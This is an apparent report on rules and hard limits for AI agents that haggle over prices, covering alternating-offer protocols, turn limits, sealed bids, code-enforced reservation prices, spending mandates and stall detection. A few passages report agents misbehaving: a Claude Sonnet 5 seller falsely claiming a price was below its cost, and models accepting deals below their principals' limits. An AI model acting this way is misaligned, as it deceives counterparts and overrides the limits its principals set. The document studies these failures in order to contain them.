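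There is stronger evidence that deadlocks come from the prompt than from shared training. In the road-sharing study, changing the instructions from aggressive to fair nearly eliminated deadlocks between copies of the same model. Agents may also keep haggling when no deal is possible because they face no penalty for delay.

Loops have the strongest link to training, since base models repeat themselves even without instructions. When agents haggle, though, having no usable way to end the conversation may matter more, since copies of Claude Opus 4 usually stopped early when they had one.

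Current models divide the surplus too differently for a shared fairness habit to explain their prices, although midpoint deals could come from human writing, where splitting the difference is common. Opening offers have a better-documented effect on prices.

Hardly any direct evidence shows whether shared training causes concession spirals, because the tests counted deals that broke a side's limit, not runs of unanswered concessions. Weak instruction-following is a well-supported explanation for the deals that broke limits in smaller and older models, which do this far more often than the strongest models. It explains less about Claude Sonnet 5, which usually calculated the loss correctly and accepted anyway. Running the two sides on different models doesn't prevent such deals, since all of GPT-4.1's below-floor sales were to a different model.

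## Writing rules of exchange that force the haggle to end

A rule that both agents must follow works regardless of why they misbehave. If the program that carries the messages blocks any message containing only thanks, the agents can't fall into a courtesy loop, whether training or a clumsy prompt made them polite. Such rules need an intermediary that both sides accept, such as an online marketplace. A firm that runs only its own agent can reject messages that break the rules, but it can't make the other side follow them.

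| Rule | Failure it bounds | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn is an offer, an acceptance or an exit | Courtesy loops and missed acceptances | Agents can repeat the same offers |
| An offer binds its sender until it expires | Haggling that restarts after an acceptance | Too many open offers at once |
| Neither side may go back on a better offer | Deadlocks in which moves cancel out | Agents can stand still |
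| Every counteroffer closes a minimum part of the gap | Loops and long deadlocks | Midpoint settlements and forced exits |
| The haggle has a last turn | Runaway message volume | Extra power for whoever makes the last offer |

### Moves and talk

The most common protocol for automated bargaining is the alternating offers protocol. As *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) describes it, an agent has three options: make a proposal, accept the previous one, or end the haggle without a deal. A program can enforce this by requiring typed messages with separate labelled fields for the move and the price.

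In the courtesy loop, the buyer's message that 75 suited it contained no move. A program that required typed messages would have returned it to the buyer's model and requested one. The seller would never have seen the message, so it could not have replied with thanks. The program also needs to limit these requests, or the loop moves from the conversation into the program. For example, it could record an exit after two failed attempts.

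An acceptance should name the offer it accepts. Otherwise, when an agent writes "accept" next to a new price, it is unclear which price it means. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for payments between agents that deals with this by computing a digital fingerprint of the last offer when both sides accept. The payment agreement can include this fingerprint, which ties the agreement to the terms of that offer.

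The agents can still talk in a separate field that has no effect on the deal. In Liang and Xu's trial, the cheapest models reached fewer deals without any prose. Another field can state the agent's role, a step that made buyers in the Salesforce study less likely to start talking like sellers. Some haggles also need turns without an offer, such as when a buyer asks about a used car's condition. The protocol can allow each side three questions, which adds at most 12 messages, including the answers.

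### Offers that bind, expire and don't get worse

Offers should be binding, meaning that the other side's acceptance completes the deal at once. Without this rule, the buyer could accept 75 and the seller could reply with 78, so an acceptance might not end the haggle. A binding offer also needs an expiry. When agents reply in seconds, an offer can lapse as soon as the other side answers with anything except an acceptance. A buyer's agent that sends binding offers to ten sellers at once could still end up with ten purchases, so its program should also cap the number of open offers.

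The time between acceptance and payment needs a deadline too. In AESP, agents that have accepted a price must still sign a payment agreement, and by default only the 24-hour limit on the whole session applies to that step. Wang leaves shorter deadlines to whoever builds the application.

Even after an offer expires, the seller should not be allowed to raise its last price, nor the buyer to lower its own. This prevents deadlocks in which one side withdraws concessions as fast as the other makes them. Under this rule, the deadlocked agents in the road-sharing example would have reached a deal in round 4.

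Language models may often break the rule against taking back concessions when nobody tells them about it. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) had GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, act as a freight broker buying transport from simulated trucking firms. A broker concedes by raising its offer, but the model lowered its offer an average of 2.64 times per haggle. The researchers changed the broker's target price once per haggle, which probably doesn't explain all of these reversals. They deliberately left the rule out of the prompt, so the figure doesn't show how well a model would follow it if told.

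Nguyen and colleagues compared the model with a pricing formula that never lowers an offer. If the broker's target falls below the formula's latest offer, the formula repeats that offer. This happened in 680 of 21,000 haggles, and only 29.7% of those ended in a deal, compared with 65.1% overall. They attribute the difference to the rule. But a broker free to lower its offer would have offered the trucking firm even less, which would probably not have produced more deals. The lower target and the thin margins in these cases are more likely causes. The rule's drawback for the broker is that it stays bound to a price above its new target.

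That cost could be large when markets move quickly. The paper mentions a day in 2026 when diesel futures rose 14%. A seller whose costs jump from 65 to 78 during a haggle shouldn't have to honour an offer of 75 indefinitely. The protocol can let it leave once its open offer lapses and start a new haggle, with a limit on restarts so that the same two agents can't keep repeating the exchange.

### A smallest step

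Even if offers can't get worse, a haggle can still be very long. With openings of 100 and 40, the agents could close the gap one cent at a time, which would take 6,000 moves. Suppose instead that every turn after the openings must close at least 2 of the gap, accept or leave. The openings take two turns, so the longest possible haggle is:

last possible turn = 2 + opening gap ÷ smallest step = 2 + 60 ÷ 2 = 32

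The gap is at most 58 after turn 3 and 56 after turn 4, and it reaches zero by turn 32. This limit holds even if both agents would otherwise keep haggling. It depends on the opening offers, and a seller that opened at 1,000 would raise it to 482 turns.

If both agents make only the smallest allowed move each time, the seller comes down by 30 in total and the buyer goes up by 30, so they meet at 70, the midpoint of their openings. The rule is meant to prevent loops, but it also steers the agents towards a midpoint deal, which again rewards an extreme opening.

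It can also force a side to leave when a good deal is still possible. Suppose the seller lists at 130 instead of 100, and both sides again move by 2 each time. By turn 42, the buyer has reached its ceiling of 80, and at turn 43 the seller offers 88. The buyer can't accept 88 or raise its offer without exceeding its ceiling, so it has to leave. The two sides lose a surplus of 15 because the seller was still 23 above its floor when the buyer had to leave.

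One remedy is to let a side repeat its offer, or hold, as long as the other side keeps conceding, and to end the haggle only when both hold in succession. The buyer could then stay at 80 while the seller came down from 88. This rule roughly doubles the longest possible haggle, because one side may do all the conceding. It also permits a concession spiral, since a seller can hold at 100 while the buyer climbs by 2 each time.

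A cap on consecutive holds limits the spiral but brings back part of the original problem. With a cap of three, the buyer in the example would run out of holds when the seller had come down only to 82, and the deal would fail over a gap of 2. With a cap of four, the seller would reach 80. No setting works for every haggle, so a firm should test the step and the number of holds on its own price ranges.

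The freight study gives some idea of the effect of conceding faster. Its formulas raised the broker's offer from a minimum towards a target over ten rounds of haggling with scripted trucking firms. Halfway through, the offer had moved about 31% of the way to the target on the slow schedule and about 71% on the fast one.

| Schedule | Haggles that ended in a deal | Share of the broker's price range saved in each deal | The two multiplied |
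|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.477 |
| Fast | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.460 |

Conceding faster produced more deals but slightly smaller savings overall. A large minimum step would probably have a similar effect, although these schedules were pricing strategies for one side, and a protocol would bind both sides.

### A last turn

A limit measured in hours is too loose for agents that reply in seconds. Two agents that exchange a message every five seconds can send 17,280 messages in 24 hours. If each message has 150 tokens and the program shows the model only the latest ten, the exchange would cost about $73 at the prices used earlier, nearly five times the surplus in the running example.

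AESP shows why a negotiation needs a round limit. It models a negotiation as a state machine with eight stages and thirteen permitted moves between them. One move leads from the counteroffer stage back to itself, so under these rules alone, agents could make counteroffers forever. Wang adds default limits of ten rounds and 24 hours per session. If a round is an offer and a reply, agents exchanging a message every five seconds would reach the ten-round limit in under two minutes. At that pace, the 24-hour limit would matter only if an agent stopped replying or a developer raised or removed the round limit.

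A turn limit gives power to whoever makes the last offer, because the other side can only accept it or get nothing. In the short price haggles, GPT-5.1 often raised its demands when it had the last offer.

When limits are private, the last offer can also prevent a deal. Suppose the seller makes that offer with a floor of 65, and thinks the buyer's ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100. It maximises its expected gain by asking 82.50, halfway between 65 and 100. If the real ceiling is 80, the buyer refuses and both principals get nothing. A buyer making the last offer would have a similar incentive to offer too little.

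The protocol can weaken this power by ending the haggle at random. If the program has a 10% chance of stopping the haggle after each refused offer, neither side knows which offer will be the last. In theory this has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9, for which Rubinstein's formula gives the opener about 53% of the surplus. Fewer than 1% of haggles would continue after 50 refusals, and a fixed limit could stop those.

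Random endings also prevent some good deals. The original haggle that ended at 75 included six refusals, and it would have had only a 53% chance of surviving six draws. A marketplace could start the draws at turn 10 to avoid cutting off ordinary haggles. The haggling trials described earlier used fixed limits, so they don't show whether language models would respond to a random limit as the theory predicts.

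### Who should concede

In 1994, Rosenschein and Zlotkin published a two-agent protocol that guarantees the haggle will end, which Endriss (2006) describes in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*. In each round, both agents make a proposal at the same time. From the second round on, each must either propose something better for the other side or repeat its last proposal. They reach a deal when either agent values the other's proposal at least as highly as its own. If both repeat themselves in the same round, the haggle ends without a deal.

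This protocol always ends because the set of possible deals is finite and no agent can return to an earlier proposal after conceding. Endriss notes that the guarantee fails if an agent never replies, and suggests treating a minute's silence as a refusal to concede. A minimum step is still useful because a finite set of prices can allow thousands of one-cent concessions.

The protocol doesn't tell an agent when to concede. In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule for this, based on how much each side would lose by giving in:

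risk = (gain from own proposal − gain from the other side's proposal) ÷ gain from own proposal

The side with the lower risk should concede, and if the risks are equal, both sides should. Each concession should be just large enough that the other side has to concede next.

Suppose the seller in the running example has come down to 78 and the buyer has come up to 68. The seller would gain 13 at its own price and 3 at the buyer's, so its risk is 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77. The buyer would gain 12 at its own price and 2 at the seller's, so its risk is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. The seller therefore concedes. At 77 the two risks would be equal, so with whole-number prices it has to go down to 76. The next steps are:

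| Seller's price | Buyer's price | Seller's risk | Buyer's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 68 | 0.77 | 0.83 | Seller |
| 76 | 68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | Buyer |
| 76 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Seller |
| 74 | 70 | 0.44 | 0.40 | Buyer |
| 74 | 72 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Seller |

With smaller steps from there, the two would meet at 72.50, the Nash bargaining solution. The economist John Harsanyi later justified the risk formula as the highest chance of failure that an agent should tolerate. For example, a seller that holds at 78 risks a certain gain of 3 for a possible gain of 13, so holding is worthwhile only if the chance of the buyer refusing is below 77%.

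Zeuthen's rule would stop a one-sided concession spiral, because after a sufficient concession the other side has to move. But haggling agents don't know each other's reservation prices, so each can calculate its own risk but not whose risk is lower. The formula also assumes that no proposal would cost either side money, which rules out openings of 100 and 40. If the agents reported their limits to a program that did the calculation, either could lie. A buyer that claimed a ceiling of 74 would lower the agreed price from 72.50 to 69.50 if the seller reported honestly.

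A marketplace can enforce the monotonic concession protocol, since anyone can see whether a price has moved towards the other side, but it can't enforce Zeuthen's rule.

### One sealed bid each

The rules can also limit the haggle to a single round. Each side submits one price in secret, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. This takes only two messages, so the agents can't loop, spiral or run up a bill. If both agents in the running example submitted their true limits, they would trade at 72.50.

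In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found that self-interested players would misstate their limits under this rule. Each extra 1 on the seller's ask adds 0.50 to the price if the trade goes through, so the seller asks for somewhat more than its floor and accepts some risk of losing the deal. The buyer bids less than its ceiling for the same reason.

Suppose both sides know that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. In the best-known equilibrium, the bids are:

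seller's ask = 25 + ⅔ × floor

buyer's bid = 8.33 + ⅔ × ceiling

With a floor of 65 and a ceiling of 80, the seller asks 68.33 and the buyer bids 61.67, so they don't trade, although a deal would create a surplus of 15. Under these formulas, the sides trade only when the ceiling exceeds the floor by at least 25. About 44% of the pairs that could profitably trade fail to do so, but their surpluses are small, so they lose only about 16% of the total possible gain.

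Better information about the market reduces this loss. If both agents knew that the limits lay between 60 and 85, the seller would ask 69.58, the buyer would bid 75.42, and they would trade at 72.50. A marketplace that publishes recent prices for similar items may therefore help sealed bidding more than any change to the rules.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the same year that the problem extends beyond sealed bids. No set of rules can make every worthwhile trade happen when each side knows only its own limit, the two limits are independent, and their possible ranges overlap so that a trade is only sometimes worthwhile. The result also assumes that both sides follow their own interests, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. They also showed that, in the 0 to 100 example, no rules can achieve a larger average gain than sealed bids with midpoint pricing.

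One way to get honest bids is to pay the seller the buyer's bid and charge the buyer the seller's ask whenever the bid is higher. Neither side's own number would affect the price it gets, so neither would gain by lying. But with a bid of 80 and an ask of 65, the seller would receive 80 and the buyer would pay 65, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 15. Entry fees could cover part of the shortfall, but on average they can't cover all of it without making some buyers or sellers prefer to stay out.

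A missed deal is therefore not always a fault in the agents or the protocol. But the theorem assumes that players shade their bids to their own advantage, and a language model may not. In a separate auction test, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* gave three agents private values of 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, a rule under which bidding one's true value is the best strategy. With one model, the agent whose value was 90 bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. With the other, it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

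Two honest agents would complete every worthwhile trade in a sealed-bid haggle. But an honest agent would get a worse price against one that shades its bid, and the auction doesn't show whether the honest model would stay honest when shading would get it a better price. An agent that bids above its own value, as the less accurate model sometimes did, can't correct the mistake later. A model may also treat its only bid as an opening offer and submit 40, so the prompt should explain that each agent gets only one bid.

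### Rules tested with language models

The same study tested a version of the turn-by-turn rules using Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for how agents built by different organisations find each other and exchange messages. A2A does not define what counts as a valid haggle. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, added typed messages for an offer, an acceptance that names the offer, and an exit with a reason. Their rules also number the turn for each offer and set a last turn that nobody can change after the start.

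A checking program sits between the agents. It sends back any message that breaks a firm rule, flags suspicious messages but still delivers them, and records everything.

To limit concession spirals, one rule bars an agent from making its offer worse for itself two turns in a row without giving a reason. This would catch the buyer that went from 40 to 60 to 75 before it reached 90, but it would also catch the seller in the original, healthy haggle, which went from 100 to 88 to 80. Agents required to concede every turn would break the rule constantly. A language model could also easily produce a reason to get around it. Counting only concessions that the other side hasn't answered, as described earlier, would target spirals more precisely.

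Another rule requires the two sides' latest claims on an item to add up to no more than the whole. Taken literally, it would forbid disagreement, because an agent could claim only what the other side had left. The researchers don't explain how the checker applied it.

They tested two small models from Meta, each bargaining with a copy of itself. The agents divided 100 units of each of two goods, A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the reverse values. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, they earn a combined 400 points, the best possible outcome. Halving both goods earns them 300, or 75% efficiency. Each condition had 30 trials.

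| Model | Condition | Agreements | Average efficiency of agreements | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 27 of 30 | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules, no checking | 30 of 30 | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules with checking | 30 of 30 | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 28 of 30 | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules, no checking | 30 of 30 | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
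| Llama 4 Scout | Rules with checking | 30 of 30 | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The rules seem to improve the agreement rate, but most of the original improvement came from a measurement error. In the first run, Llama 3.1 appeared to agree in only 70% of free conversations, but the software that looked for agreements in the prose had missed some. A new run with better software gave 90%. The researchers then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements. In one, the agent had stated the agreed division without writing "ACCEPT", and in the other it had written the word on the wrong line. In the third failure, an agent had added "ACCEPT" to its own new proposal.

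The corrected rate is 29 of 30, or about 97%, and 30 of 30 is not meaningfully better. The main demonstrated benefit of typed messages is therefore that a program can reliably recognise an agreement. This is still useful in a live marketplace, where missing two real agreements in 30 would leave the agents haggling over deals they had already made.

The researchers consider the lower variation with checking their most robust result. For Llama 3.1, the standard deviation rose from 10.2 to 15.2 points with the rules alone, then fell to 8.3 when checking was added. For Llama 4 Scout, the fall from 6.6 to 5.8 with checking is small enough to be chance in groups of 30. The results don't include how often the checker intervened, so it is hard to tell how it reduced the variation.

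The rules had a smaller effect on the quality of the deals. In free conversation, both models averaged about what they would have got by splitting everything in half. With the rules, Llama 3.1 did hardly better, while Llama 4 Scout gained about 7 points. The study didn't test mixed pairs or haggling over a single price, and it didn't measure the checker's cost or delay.

An exchange can also end on time but fail. In a third task, three copies of Llama 3.1 had to agree on how to share five jobs within six rounds, using a strict message format. They succeeded in 1 of 24 trials. The researchers kept no transcripts of this task, so they could only suggest causes, such as three small models having difficulty agreeing on exactly the same division.

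*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) builds an exchange with similar rules, including typed messages and deadlines, but tests it with short Python scripts instead of language models. The results cover message volume and delay, and have no bearing on how models haggle.

Checking a message's form doesn't show whether its content is true. The Claude Sonnet 5 seller that falsely said 25 was below its cost could have made that claim in the chat field beside a valid offer, and a checker that reads only moves and prices would have delivered the message.

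## Setting limits that the agents cannot override

A firm that runs only one of the two agents can't impose rules on the other, but it can control what its own agent sends, spends and signs by setting hard limits, which ordinary program code enforces. An instruction in the prompt is weaker because the model may misapply it and the other agent can argue against it, whereas code enforces a limit regardless of what the other agent argues.

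### Checking the price before it counts

A reservation-price check blocks any outgoing message whose price is worse than the principal's limit. It must cover offers as well as acceptances, since offers may be binding. It should also run while there are turns left, because blocking the last message prevents the loss but ends the negotiation, as happened in one of Claude Sonnet 5's blocked trades.

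The check needs to use the full cost. *Checkout Capability*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for orders placed through software agents, lists shipping, tax and fees separately from the item's price. If a buyer's agent with a ceiling of 80 agrees to 78 plus 5 for shipping, it exceeds the ceiling by 3, but the deal would still pass a check on the item price alone.

Even a correct check doesn't make an agent bargain well. The table works through the earlier case of two agents that open at 100 and 40 and split the difference. Here, the seller's program replaces any offer below the floor with an offer of 65.

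| Turn | Agent | Midpoint of the last two offers | Offer sent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Seller | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | Buyer | 55 | 55 | 15 |
| 5 | Seller | 62.50 | 65 | 10 |
| 6 | Buyer | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| 7 | Seller | 62.50 | 65 | 5 |
| 8 | Buyer | 62.50 | 62.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | Buyer | 63.75 | 63.75 | 1.25 |
| 12 | Buyer | 64.38 | 64.38 | 0.62 |

Each raise by the buyer halves the gap without closing it. When offers are in whole cents, whether the agents reach a deal depends on rounding. If the buyer's program rounds half a cent up, the offers meet at turn 24. If it rounds down, the buyer stays at 64.99 and the agents deadlock over one cent. If the smallest allowed step were 2 and the seller could hold its price, the buyer would accept 65 at turn 12.

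At 65 the seller earns nothing, and at the model prices used earlier it has also paid about 5 cents for its side of the 24 messages. To earn something, the seller can give the program a limit above its real floor. With 68 in the code, the same buyer would move gradually towards 68 and the seller would gain 3, but the seller would lose any sale to a buyer whose ceiling was between 65 and 68. The higher limit also hides the real floor, which a seller reveals if it repeats 65.00 at every turn.

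If the buyer always splits the difference, the limit set in code acts as a take-it-or-leave-it price, so it carries the same risk of missing a deal.

Each principal should run its own check, since nobody else needs to know its limit. A marketplace that held both limits could stop a haggle before it started if the buyer's ceiling was below the seller's floor. But a buyer could then submit a series of false ceilings and use the results to find the seller's floor. If the floor was between 0 and 100, this would take at most seven tries to the nearest whole number. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to accept only one figure per buyer for each item.

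The check limits only the price, so a seller held at 65 could still offer free delivery that costs its principal 4. The firm can put a money value on each term and check the total, or it can forbid the agent to change anything except the price.

### Capping messages, tokens and money

A price check won't stop agents that keep talking without making a bad offer, so a firm also needs to limit the length of the exchange. Suppose the longest successful haggle in a trial took 14 messages. A cap of 20 would allow somewhat longer ones, and by the earlier estimate a 20-message haggle costs the two sides about 8 cents in total.

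That estimate assumes one model call per message and no hidden reasoning. In a sales experiment, Nakatsu and Wang used a team of three agents that each drafted a message and then voted on the drafts, so every message took six model calls. Four messages took 24 calls and a median of about 55,000 tokens, roughly three quarters of which were reasoning that never appeared in a message. A firm that caps only the number or length of messages could therefore pay many times what it expects. It should also cap model calls and billed tokens, and count every retry.

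Each firm has to cap its own model bill, because only its own program can block calls to its model. A marketplace can cap the traffic between the agents. Shopify, for example, sets a stricter rate limit on checkout calls than on cart calls, and advises agents to make their changes in the cart first. A rate limit slows a loop but doesn't end it. A cap on each haggle doesn't cover restarts or parallel haggles, which need the daily count described earlier.

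An agent's total spending needs its own cap, because a ceiling of 80 per item still allows the agent to spend 800 on ten items. *Payment Mandate*, part of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), describes how a buyer can give a payment provider such caps. The buyer signs an authorisation, called a mandate, which can include a price range, a total budget, a number of uses and a list of permitted sellers. Checking the budget requires a running total of what the agent has already spent under the mandate.

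The specification defines the price range in cents, so a ceiling of $80 is entered as 8000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that followed the example's format and entered 80.00 might block every purchase above 80 cents. If the checking program read the figure as dollars, the correct entry of 8000 would let the agent spend $8,000. The operator should test the cap with a payment just above it and one just below.

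A payment provider sees only the final purchase. It can stop a buyer from paying 90, but it can't stop an exchange of 300 messages that ends without a purchase, and it has no reason to object when the buyer pays 79 for something the seller would have sold at 66.

### Detecting a stall and recovering from it

A message cap eventually ends every negotiation, and a stall detector ends the hopeless ones sooner. It checks for signs such as a run of messages with unchanged terms or a gap between offers that has stopped shrinking. Either principal can run a detector on its own transcript, but a marketplace can stop both agents at once.

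The program also needs a rule for what to do when the detector goes off. It can leave the negotiation, which is right for a buyer with a ceiling of 60 facing a final price of 72. If a deal may still be possible, it could first try once to restart the exchange.

Nakatsu and Wang tested a recovery step of this kind in October 2026. Their agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried to win a meeting with a simulated research executive at a crypto fund. A program granted the meeting only when a message matched fixed word patterns, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the executive's replies. They did 30 runs, five in each of six set-ups.

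Half the runs tested whether written sales principles and supervising models could steer the agents towards the right message. In five runs without these aids, the agents won no meetings. They won one with the principles and a directing model, and two when a reviewing model and a format check were added. All three meetings came from the first message, so the agents never recovered when it failed. The extra models raised the number of calls by 17% to 38%.

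In the other 15 runs, the executive told the agents to follow a link and sign a confidentiality agreement, which their rules forbade. The agents declined, and a fixed rule in the program detected the deadlock every time. The set-ups differed in what the program did next.

| Program's response to the deadlock | Meetings won | Median model calls |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | 0 of 5 | 24 |
| Clear the agents' transcript and send a fixed message | 5 of 5 | 24 |
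| Clear the transcript and ask the model to write the message | 5 of 5, all with the fixed message | 27 |

When the program asked the model for a message, a code check rejected all five attempts and sent the fixed text instead. The reviewing model had approved four of the five. The code check was stricter than the executive's own rules, so some of the rejected messages might have worked, but the researchers didn't keep them.

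The contrast between 0 of 5 and 5 of 5 is less informative than it looks. When the models steered alone, the program ended the run as soon as it detected the deadlock, so they never had a turn to escape it. The researchers also wrote both the executive's rules and the fixed message that satisfied them, and that message would have won a meeting on the first turn.

The test shows that code can recognise a known deadlock and send a prepared reply without another model call. It does not show that clearing the transcript helped. Clearing cut the agents' history from a median of 4,789 characters to 76, but the executive's decision depended on the words of the latest message, and the fixed message would have been the same with or without the history.

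Five runs per set-up are too few to measure a success rate. Nakatsu and Wang calculate that five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. They were also testing their own system on a sales pitch for their own firm's service, although they released the code and logs and reported that three of their six advance predictions failed. The test also differed from two models haggling over a price, because the deadlock was over a forbidden demand and the counterpart was a set of rules.

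When agents haggle over price, nobody knows in advance which message will work. A cautious recovery would save both sides' best offers in a separate list, clear the rest of the transcript, and send one fixed message that states the principal's last price and asks the other agent to accept or leave. The program should then stop regardless of the reply, as it did in the test, so that the recovery can't become another loop.

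A stall detector does not bound an exchange in which the agents keep making real changes to the terms, as in a concession spiral, and it does not prevent a bad deal reached quickly.

### Asking a person above a set amount

A person's approval can catch bad deals that are within the agent's limits. The principal should choose the amount above which approval is required, and the marketplace or payment provider should enforce this so that the agent can't skip approval. In UCP, the merchant can mark an order as needing the buyer's review (the specification's example is an order above $500) and hand it over to the buyer. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the consent screen to run on ordinary code, with no language model handling what the person sees or signs.

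An approval threshold of 500 per order doesn't limit total spending, because an agent can buy many items at 80 in separate orders without anyone reviewing them. The threshold should therefore also apply to the running daily total with each seller. The selling firm can similarly require approval for discounts, for example those of more than 30% off the list price.

Approval also takes time, while offers between agents may lapse in seconds. The agent should ask for approval before it accepts an offer, or the protocol should allow a conditional acceptance with a longer expiry. UCP's checkout sessions expire after six hours by default, so a request sent at 8 p.m. would expire by 2 a.m.

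The person should see the price, the principal's limit and the list of offers. The agent's own opinion of the deal is a poor substitute for these, as the anchoring experiment showed.

### What the commerce and payment protocols fix

Four published protocols cover parts of a purchase by agents. A2A carries messages between agents, and AP2 covers the authority to pay. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and UCP both cover checkout, and ACP also has its own payment authorisation.

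| Protocol | Spending authority | Offer expiry | Turn count | Termination | Record of consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | None among its documented operations | None among its documented operations | None among its documented operations | A task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | None among its documented operations |
| AP2 | Price range, budget, number of uses, permitted sellers | The authority to pay can expire, but there is no offer to expire | Silent | A receipt accepts or rejects the checkout or payment | Signed mandates for the checkout and the payment, with receipts |
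| Agentic Commerce Protocol | One payment up to a maximum, to one merchant | The payment token expires | Silent | The agent completes or cancels the checkout | The token names the merchant, session and maximum, but not the goods |
| UCP | The person confirms the order, or AP2 mandates authorise it | The checkout session expires | Silent | The checkout is completed or cancelled | Signed terms if both sides use the AP2 extension |

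None of the four limits the number of turns or defines a counteroffer. For A2A, this conclusion is based on its documented operations and task states. The Agentic AI Foundation lists operations for sending a message and for fetching, listing, cancelling and following a task. Two agents can put a price in a message, but the protocol handles it like any other message. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* classes "input required" as an interruption, so a task can pause for an answer and resume. Nothing in the listed states prevents two agents from repeating this indefinitely.

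UCP also does not provide for bargaining, and it is more restrictive. The buyer's request contains an item and a quantity but no price field, so the buyer cannot make an offer in it. The merchant sets the price and may reduce it for a claim such as store membership. In UCP's specification, "negotiation" means two programs settling which features both support.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) doesn't cover offers either. It covers creating, updating, completing and cancelling a checkout, and Stripe's list of its building blocks adds product catalogues, authentication and order tracking. Its payment rules, set out in *Delegate payment*, limit each token to a single use, a maximum amount, one merchant and an expiry time. AP2 explicitly leaves other protocols to define how a buyer and merchant arrive at a checkout.

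Two agents would have to haggle in ordinary messages and then use these protocols for the sale. Suppose they agree on 75 over A2A. The seller's software creates a UCP checkout at 75 and signs it. The buyer's agent pays under an AP2 mandate with a maximum of 80, and the payment provider checks the amount.

This sequence limits some losses. The signed checkout stops the seller from charging 78 after agreeing to 75. Once both sides have agreed to use mandates, UCP requires the session to fail if either tries to complete it without them. A buyer that has raised its offer to 90 can't pay. But the seller's floor appears nowhere in the mandate, so if the seller agrees to 60, only its own software can refuse to create the checkout. That software is a natural place to check the floor, because UCP requires the merchant's checkout logic to be deterministic.

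AP2 also forbids a buying agent to present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. An agent that follows this rule with binding offers out to ten sellers would pay only one of them, leaving up to nine deals unpaid. The rule depends on the buying agent's compliance, but AP2 elsewhere treats that agent as a possible attacker. A principal should therefore also limit the mandate to one use, which the payment provider has to check.

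The expiry times on AP2 mandates are too long to work as turn limits. AP2 recommends the shortest time that lets the agent finish its task, and the mandate in its worked example lasts an hour, enough for 720 messages at one every five seconds.

A mandate limits an agent only on the terms the principal writes into it. In an example from an earlier version of AP2, the buyer authorises an agent to find "cool red shoes in my size" and sets an expiry time but no maximum price. AP2's signed record is meant to serve as evidence in a dispute, but it covers only the checkout and the payment. It would not include a seller's false claim about its costs, so each firm needs to keep its own log of the haggle.

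### A checklist for the operator

The limits on large losses come first below, followed by the limits on wasted messages. The dollar figures are for the running example, and a firm should replace them with results from its own trial.

1. **Put the reservation price in code.** Check every offer and acceptance against the full cost, including delivery and fees. The buyer's limit is 80. The seller's is 65, or 68 if it wants a minimum gain.
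2. **Limit what the agent can pay.** Ask the payment provider for a single use, a maximum of 8000 cents and the shortest workable expiry. Name the permitted sellers if the firm knows them.
3. **Limit the total.** Set a daily budget across all haggles and a maximum number of open binding offers.
4. **Set the approval amount.** Apply it to single orders and to running totals, and make sure that offers stay open long enough for a person to answer.
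5. **Cap each haggle.** Allow 20 messages, and set separate caps on model calls, billed tokens and retries. Tell the agent about the message cap in its prompt, so that it can make its last offer in time.
6. **Cap each day.** Count restarts and parallel haggles towards the same total.
7. **Set the stall detector below the message cap.** Start with six messages of unchanged terms, if the trial supports that threshold. Check for an informal acceptance, allow one recovery message, and then leave.
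8. **Keep the record.** Store every offer, message, blocked action and limit that triggered, with the time and the model version.
9. **Try to break each limit before using real money.** Run haggles with no possible deal, a missing acceptance command, an offer one cent past the limit and a counterpart that never stops replying. Repeat the tests whenever the provider updates the model.
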